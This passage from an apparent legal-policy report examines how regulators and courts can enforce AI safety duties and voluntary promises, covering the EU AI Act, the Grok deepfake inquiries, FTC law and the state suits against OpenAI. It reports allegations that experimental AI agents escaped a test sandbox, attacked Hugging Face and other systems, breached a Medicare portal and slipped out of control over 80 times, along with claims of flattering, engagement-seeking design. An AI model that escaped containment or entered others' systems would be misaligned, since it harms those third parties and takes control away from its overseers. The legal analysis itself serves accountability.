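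2. **Model evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also investigate systemic risks directly. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
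4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The same article lets the Commission require a company to limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.
5. **Fine.** The ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore face a fine of up to $600 million.

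Under Article 93, the Commission can also take safeguards that a company proposes during talks with the AI Office, make them binding, and close the matter. The result resembles an American consent order.

Evaluation may be the bottleneck, because required safeguards depend on it and it takes technical staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has enough legal power but needs more political backing, money and expertise.

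### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

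The Commission's tone then hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

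On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The requests are formal legal steps, but the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, an evaluation, a required measure or a fine against either company.

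### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. If this exclusion applies, the European Commission may have no case over the break-ins, even if the companies were careless.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this position because it names development as a source of the risks that a company must assess. A company could hardly assess those risks if its duties began only at release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a related theory, that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

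Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no consensus on the point. He described the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". A model that has never left the laboratory is not yet a product in that sense. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But that phrase was written for planned trials outside a laboratory, and it fits poorly with a test that was supposed to stay isolated. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the test went wrong.

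Timing is another difficulty, because the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Both companies' break-ins were public by 31 July, when Commission officials commented on them in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Although the duties already existed, a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before it had the power to do so. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected or a report that it never filed. Inaccurate answers to the requests would be even easier to punish.

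### Grok and the older laws

Regulators do not always need a law about AI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing such images on 7 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 23,000 sexualised images of children. X said on 14 January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers.

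Three authorities opened inquiries within six weeks of one another, each under a law that predates the scandal.

| Authority | Legal basis | Inquiry opened | Early steps | Latest firm milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | On 8 January, ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | Outcome still awaited on 3 December |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January 2026 | On 5 January, gave X four days to explain its safeguards | Formal investigation of X |
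| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 17 February 2026 | Announced no interim order when it opened the inquiry | Formal inquiry into X's European company |

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X had published three annual risk reports and that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If the European Commission agrees, it can penalise the missing assessment without proving that the model was defective. X chose which services to cover, much as developers choose the content of their frameworks under SB 53, but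 the Commission can overrule X because the law defines what a platform has to assess.

Ofcom's inquiry exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly, or face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The act applied to X, where users shared the images. But Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over the images created in the separate Grok app, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. In February the British government announced that it would extend the law to close the gap.

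The Irish inquiry treats the pictures as personal data. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if software has altered it, so X needed a lawful reason to process it. The GDPR also requires companies to assess high-risk processing before they start it, so the Irish regulator is examining whether X made this assessment before it offered the feature. That duty applied before anyone had been harmed.

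Ireland's Data Protection Commission has acted much faster in the past. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. The later inquiry began after the images had spread, when a suspension could no longer protect the people in them.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" tools, AI systems that create sexualised images of people without their consent. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another provision or should have enforced the ones it had. Her criticism of slow enforcement is fair, but if the function itself is illegal, a regulator no longer has to establish whether Grok belonged in X's risk report.

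The Commission may soon apply the Digital Services Act to OpenAI too. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brings similar duties to assess and reduce risk. These duties concern the service the public uses, so they would not settle the dispute over models in testing.

### Do the penalties survive in court?

The clearest test so far came in Italy, where the regulator lost in court. The data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failed to report a March 2023 data breach and lacked a proper system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian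 revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

The Garante's earlier, provisional order had achieved more than the fine. On 30 March 2023, before making any final finding, the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The fine took 20 months and was overturned at its first full review.

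One Italian ruling on privacy law is weak evidence about the AI Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union will hear challenges to fines under the Act, and it can cancel, reduce or increase them. X's challenge to the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on it in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules in the Digital Services Act may set a closer precedent. The decision to fine X took almost two years and is separate from the Grok inquiry. The US government has said it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

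The Commission is preparing for long disputes. It normally has five years to impose a fine under the AI Act, but draft rules would restart that period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) adds that companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The extra time would help the AI Office, which has few staff. Companies could argue on appeal that the restricted access prevented them from defending themselves properly.

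### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

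No Australian AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. In December 2025 the government had set aside earlier plans for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and chosen to rely on existing laws. Two of those laws are relevant, but neither fits the case well.

When a data breach is likely to cause serious harm, the Privacy Act requires the organisation holding the data to notify the people affected and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. In a break-in, that organisation is normally the victim, which may not know that anything has happened. The company whose agent broke in knows more but has no equivalent duty unless it also holds personal information taken from the portal.

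Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, and the police would ordinarily enforce it. But a person commits the offence only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If an AI agent chose the target without instructions, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who met both conditions.

By November the government was planning tougher rules on AI. Requiring developers to report incidents, whether or not they caused serious harm, would deal most directly with the three-month silence. But a deadline alone might not be enough. Reporting periods usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could report late without missing the deadline. The law would also have to require adequate monitoring, as Article 55 arguably does through its duties to track incidents and reduce risk.

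### Who can act before harm occurs?

American enforcers can act before harm occurs. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge an unfair practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, even if it has not yet done so. California's attorney general can ask a judge to stop a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and can seek penalties under SB 53 whether or not anyone was hurt. But in each case the enforcer must first identify a likely breach of the law, and must usually persuade a judge if the company refuses to stop.

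The European Commission can act earlier than American regulators and with less outside approval. It can demand documents or test a model because it suspects a systemic risk, without alleging that the company has broken any rule. It can then order safeguards or a recall on its own authority, and a company that disagrees has to challenge the order in court afterwards. The Garante acted similarly against ChatGPT in 2023. Ofcom and the Irish regulator are more like American regulators when it comes to the most drastic measures, since Ofcom needs a court order to block a service and the Irish regulator went to the High Court in 2024.

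This advantage is greatest for models on sale in Europe. A recall would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from experimental models inside OpenAI. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also respond to a market restriction by saying they have shut the model down and switched to another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can require, potentially including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such a limit could have prevented the attack, but only if the Act applies to models in testing.

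## Can a company be sued for breaking a safety promise it made voluntarily?

It can, but the plaintiff usually has to show that the promise misled people. In the United States the main route is consumer-protection law, which covers a company's public statements even if it had no duty to make them. Regulators have used it since the 1990s against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. Florida and eight other states are now applying it to OpenAI's statements about safety.

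### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Commission can enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it. The Commission's 1983 policy statement breaks deception into three elements.

The Commission must prove that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead, but not that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the statement. A true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out something that changes its meaning. For example, a developer would be at risk if it advertised outside testing of its model but did not disclose that the testers had advised against releasing it. A factual claim about performance also implies that the company has evidence for it. A developer that says its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests needs a test that supports the figure before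 it publishes the claim.

The Commission then considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the statement. It judges the overall impression, so small print does not correct a misleading headline. If the company addresses a particular group, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement. For example, a parent will take "safe for teens" more literally than an AI researcher would.

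Finally, the statement must be material, meaning likely to affect someone's choice about the product. The Commission presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, which helps in a case over an assurance about teenagers. The presumption is less helpful for a framework on biological weapons, because a student who wants help with an essay has probably never thought about one when choosing a chatbot. A business that gives an AI agent access to its servers would make a better witness, since the developer's promise to keep its agents under control describes part of what the business is buying.

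The Commission has brought deception cases over AI products meant to protect people. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, of overstating how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. That case concerned a product's performance, which is easier to test than a developer's account of its internal precautions.

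### Unfairness and the state laws

A company that promises nothing can still violate Section 5 by acting unfairly. Under a test that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

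Substantial injury includes physical harm, financial loss, and small losses to many people, but usually not emotional distress alone. Warnings help a company with the second condition only for people who see them, so they don't help when an AI agent takes a stranger's data from somebody else's server.

Weighing harms against benefits would probably be the hardest part of a case against an AI developer. The Commission would have to identify a precaution and show that the harm it prevents outweighs the expense, delay and lost usefulness it causes. That may be easy to show for a properly isolated test network but difficult for a six-month delay to a model that millions of people want. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to pursue a hotel group for careless data security, even though no regulation specified which precautions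 the company had to take.

Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and many are modelled on Section 5, but the differences can matter. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out Florida's tests for deception and unfairness. Deception means misleading a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment, which is close to the federal rule. Unfairness is broader than under federal law because it includes practices that offend established public policy and are immoral, unethical or oppressive, language that Congress left out of the federal test. Florida also pleads the narrower federal conditions, presumably in case the court applies them.

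State laws also let more people sue. Nearly every state allows suits by consumers, though they generally must have suffered a loss themselves. A subscriber who paid for a tool because its maker called it safe may be able to count the subscription price as a loss. Someone who never used the product but worries about the company's conduct has no claim.

### Facts, promises and sales talk

A company's statement is easiest to challenge when it misstates a present fact. For example, if a company says its staff cannot read users' conversations when they can, the statement is false from the day it is published.

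A promise about the future is harder to sue over, because the company may have been sincere. A company that promises annual audits and then runs out of money has broken its promise, but it did not necessarily mislead anyone when it made it. For common-law fraud, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the company never intended to perform. Section 5 does not require proof of intent, but the promise must still have given consumers a false impression. One way to show this is that the company had no budget or plan for keeping the promise. Another is that the company left the promise on its website after it stopped following it, because the page then made a false statement about its current practice. Many privacy cases rest on this reasoning.

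Courts treat vague praise, such as "the world's best coffee", as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on and nobody can prove false. Safety language can be just as vague, but a general phrase beside specific claims may contribute to a misleading impression.

Suppose that a developer sells a coding agent to businesses and publishes these three sentences:

- "We test every agent on a network with no connection to the internet."
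- "If a model reaches our critical level for hacking, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards."
- "We aspire to set the highest standard for safe and beneficial AI."

The company's absolute statement about the test network could support a deception claim by itself. A plaintiff would need network settings or logs showing that the company ran at least one test on a connected network while the statement was public. Sales records or customers' security questionnaires could show that the promise mattered to customers. The company's best defense would be that it had isolated the network and the agent broke out through a flaw nobody knew about. The plaintiff would then need evidence of what the engineers knew, such as reports of earlier escapes.

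To win a claim over the conditional sentence about hacking, a plaintiff has to prove that the model reached the critical level, that the company released it, and that no laboratory had approved the safeguards. The release is public and the laboratory can say what it approved, but the company holds the test results and decides what "critical" means, so it can answer that the condition was not met. OpenAI gave this kind of answer about GPT-5.3-Codex when it said that one of the conditions for extra safeguards had not arisen. The most useful evidence would be an internal message in which the company's staff concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

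A separate claim based on the aspiration to the highest standard would almost certainly fail, because there is no agreed measure of that standard and a company can aspire to something it has not achieved. Internal documents might show that the aspiration was insincere, for instance if executives had decided to drop safety work altogether. Even then, a plaintiff would need evidence, perhaps a survey, that customers read the sentence as a statement about how the company operates.

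### Withdrawing a promise openly

A company can usually drop a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development. Customers who sign up after a clear announcement cannot claim that the old policy misled them. If the company instead leaves the policy published but secretly stops following it, it misleads every new customer who relies on it. Deception law treats the two cases differently, even if the product is equally dangerous in both, because it protects people's ability to make an informed choice.

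Openly withdrawing a promise does not excuse false statements the company made earlier, and the withdrawal may not bind people who have already relied on the promise. In 2004 the Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held, which the Commission called unfair. By the same reasoning, if an AI company withdraws a promise of outside testing, a business that had already paid for a year's access because of that promise has a stronger complaint than one that subscribes after the withdrawal.

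The announcement must also be easy to notice. In February 2024 the Commission's staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. A developer that edits page 40 of its safety framework while its sales team keeps repeating the old promise has not effectively withdrawn that promise.

### Why a first violation is cheap and a second one is not

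For a first violation of Section 5, the Commission can usually get an order but no civil penalty. It can seek penalties if the company broke an earlier order, broke a rule or statute that carries them, such as the federal children's online privacy law, or knew that the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. A typical broken promise about AI safety fits none of these exceptions.

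Refunds are also difficult to obtain. For decades the Commission got them through section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it go straight to a federal court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section authorises injunctions but no monetary relief. Section 19 still allows refunds and damages, though not punitive damages. Unless the company broke a specific rule, the Commission must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company may still agree to pay in a settlement, but it knows that the Commission's position is weak.

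The order is therefore the main result of a first case, as Facebook's history shows. In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. For example, Facebook had told them they could restrict information to friends, but apps those friends used could still collect it. The company settled and paid nothing. The consent order, which became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required the company to run a privacy programme and have outsiders assess it every two years.

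In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaching that order, partly by continuing to let apps collect data from users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and a judge approved the settlement the following April. The government could seek that much only because it was enforcing the order rather than Facebook's original privacy promises. Each breach of the order carried a penalty of up to $42,530 at the time, and Facebook had well over 100 million American users. The settlement also required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter.

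The precedent has weaknesses. Seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and the accounting firm PwC had found Facebook's privacy controls effective during that time. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement because they thought it too lenient.

An order also has to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" data security without defining it. An order requiring an AI developer to maintain "adequate safeguards" could fail for the same reason. The Commission would do better to require a specific kind of isolation for test networks and quarterly outside inspections.

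State attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation. Florida, for example, can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This may be one reason why the states have sued OpenAI over its safety claims before the Commission has. The Commission has an inquiry into companion chatbots under way.

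### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state court for Highlands County. No state had sued OpenAI before. The complaint has ten counts, and all except fraudulent misrepresentation name Altman as well as the companies.

| Count | Legal claim | Main allegation |
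|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate warnings, testing or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Users had to accept fixed terms without a fair chance to understand the product |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | OpenAI made false claims about safety, reliability and testing |
| 4 | Unfair practices involving children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without parental consent |
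| 5 | Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in design, testing and warnings |
| 6 | Gross negligence | OpenAI disregarded a known danger, including warnings from its own scientists |
| 7 | Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn of self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline |
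| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise |
| 10 | Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct endangers public health and safety |

Only the third and ninth counts in Florida's complaint depend mainly on what OpenAI said. The complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website saying that it was "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). It also quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also challenges OpenAI's claims about reliability, including Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". More unusually, it argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language amount to a false claim to have human characteristics.

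These statements vary in legal strength. OpenAI can call the sentence about its mission an aspiration, and "built with safety in mind" is hard to disprove when the company employs safety researchers. The assurance about teenagers is the strongest for Florida's case because it addresses parents, concerns safety, and describes how the product works by default. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check, and that parents received alerts only if they had linked their child's account to their own, and then only in limited situations. OpenAI can respond that the assurance says "helps", and that a safeguard can help without preventing every harm.

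The claim about testing depends more on internal evidence. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google and tested the model for one week when it needed months of testing. The closest thing to a specific promise is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. To prove deception, the state would have to show that consumers received a misleading message about testing, and a framework that few of them have read may not be enough.

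The complaint also describes OpenAI's pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest chips. But the pledge, announced in July 2023, covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and was spread over four years, so a low share in the first year would not necessarily break it. OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team in May 2024 is better evidence that it had abandoned the pledge. Florida uses the episode as background and does not list it among the deceptive statements, perhaps because the pledge led few people to choose ChatGPT.

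Florida wants permanent orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting young children's data without parental consent. Besides the civil penalties, it seeks damages, including triple and punitive damages, and money to deal with the alleged nuisance. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, welcomed the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* as proof that "no law has an AI exemption". Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation over ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Uthmeier's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

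OpenAI first responded by moving the suit to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to the federal children's privacy law raised a federal question. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had cited the federal statute as one of several ways to prove an unfair practice, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sided with Florida and returned the case to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge also found that the case did not qualify for complete preemption, the rule that a few federal statutes replace state law so fully that a state claim counts as a federal one. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

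On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Its requests include an end to misrepresentations about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, a ban on its use by minors in Florida, and a halt to the development of new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

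A deception claim supports the request about false statements but not the halt to development, because OpenAI could cure a deception by correcting what it says. To get the halt, Florida has to rely on unfairness, nuisance or negligence, and explain why a Florida judge should control research in California. Florida says in its motion that OpenAI and Altman have "publicly endorsed" such an injunction, referring to Altman's calls for AI development to slow down. But a person can favour rules for the whole industry without agreeing to an order against one company. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November.

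### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they coordinated their work, share outside lawyers and use long identical passages, but each filed in its own state's courts. With Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. One court could dismiss "safe" as sales talk while another sends the question to a jury. OpenAI would have to defend all nine cases, because winning in one state would not end the cases in the others.

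The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and of calling its product "trustworthy and reliable" when it was neither. They say the product encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, a claim Montana also brings under its privacy law. They further argue that OpenAI made its models flattering and human-like to keep users engaged and dependent.

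The states rely more than Florida's complaint does on an overall impression of safety. They say OpenAI built up that impression through several signals:

- its origins as a nonprofit
- its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research
- the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app

An age rating is useful evidence because it is specific and parents see it when they decide whether to install the app. The nonprofit history is weaker evidence. It may have made people trust the company, but they can learn little from it about what ChatGPT will say to a teenager.

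The suits also extend consumer law to AI agents. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence that its agents can commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which will be difficult to fit into deception law unless the state can connect the tests to something OpenAI told its customers. Unfairness looks like a better basis, since the people whose systems an escaped agent enters have no chance to avoid the harm.

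OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, the company adds that no system can be perfect and lists parental controls, break reminders and safeguards suited to users' ages. It had introduced a teenage version with stronger protections in August. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The safeguards are relevant to OpenAI's current claims, but the August changes cannot show that its earlier assurances were true. The states may cite those changes as proof that OpenAI could have done more sooner.

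All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. According to the Platformer report, the same consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. That gives OpenAI a reason to take the suits seriously, though a social media company's settlement is weak evidence of how a judge would treat claims about a chatbot. More states could follow. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a coalition had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics and that the company was cooperating. In early December, the October suits were only seven weeks old, which was too soon for a ruling on the merits.

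### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

Liability for voluntary promises gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, as SB 53 does. It may also persuade a company to publish nothing beyond what a statute requires. Privacy law gives this objection some support, because after two decades of enforcement, many companies have long privacy policies that reserve broad rights and promise very little.

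Companies make safety promises because they gain from them. A hospital or bank considering an AI agent will ask for written assurances, and a developer that refuses may lose the sale. This pressure from customers encourages promises about the dangers they worry about, but it works poorly for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

Avoiding safety promises also gives a company only limited protection. Claims of unfairness and negligence do not depend on a promise, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Besides, a promise that a company can break in secret without consequence may do harm, because customers and legislators who believe it will take fewer precautions of their own.

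If courts dismiss every general assurance as sales talk and enforce only precise ones, the lawyers who recommend vagueness will be right. The states' focus on the overall impression would reduce the advantage of vagueness, because a company could also be liable for a vague reassurance. Taken too far, though, that approach would make any public discussion of safety legally risky, including honest discussion of safeguards that might fail.

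Enforcers can limit the damage by choosing cases in which the company knew its statement no longer matched its practice. They should be more tolerant of forecasts that turn out wrong and of changes a company announces. A developer could then publish a precise threshold, find that it doesn't work, and say so without inviting a lawsuit.

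## What does California have to prove in its suit over the Hugging Face attack?

California has to persuade a court in San Francisco that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled people about its precautions, and still endangers the public. The state relies on two laws that predate AI. The Unfair Competition Law, a consumer-protection statute, covers how a company does business, including what it tells the public. Public nuisance law addresses the danger itself, so it can apply to a company that has made no promise and sold no product.

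The suit appears to be the first by a state over the attack, according to a BBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Florida sued in June, before the attack, and eight states sued in October, but those cases are mainly about ChatGPT.

### The attack and the other incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet and away from other people's computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents using these models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used a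 shared message board and about 700 of them went on to attack, taking some 17,600 separate actions.

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. This may be the most damaging fact in the case, because it will make it hard for OpenAI to show that it was watching its agents closely.

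The complaint also covers attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites, and on foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, a swarm of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number shows how often OpenAI's controls failed, but gives little information about how serious the failures were. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. A judge would need to know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, since a single agent opening a forbidden web page and hundreds of agents breaking into a company might each count as one incident.

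### Three grounds in the Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Each is a separate ground, and California needs to prove only one. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone did. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides these cases without a jury, even if the state asks for penalties.

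A business practice is **unlawful** under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, and the attorney general can then use the Unfair Competition Law's remedies. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, expects California to use this route to enforce AB 2013, a state law on disclosing training data that has no enforcement provision of its own. Private plaintiffs have tried the same ground against OpenAI, in a suit alleging that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

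For the Hugging Face attack, an obvious law for California to borrow is its Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. News reports on the state's suit do not mention the act, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under it on 29 September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit".

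A claim under this Act would depend on whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI can argue that none of its staff knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff must still prove what OpenAI knew. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that it does not apply to a suit by the state, whose computers the agents did not attack.

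The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, in particular by never setting up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, Headwaters Wire reports. Breaking a company policy is not unlawful in itself. The breach helps the state more on the other two grounds, because it suggests that OpenAI had identified a sensible precaution and did not take it, and that any public claim to follow the policy was false.

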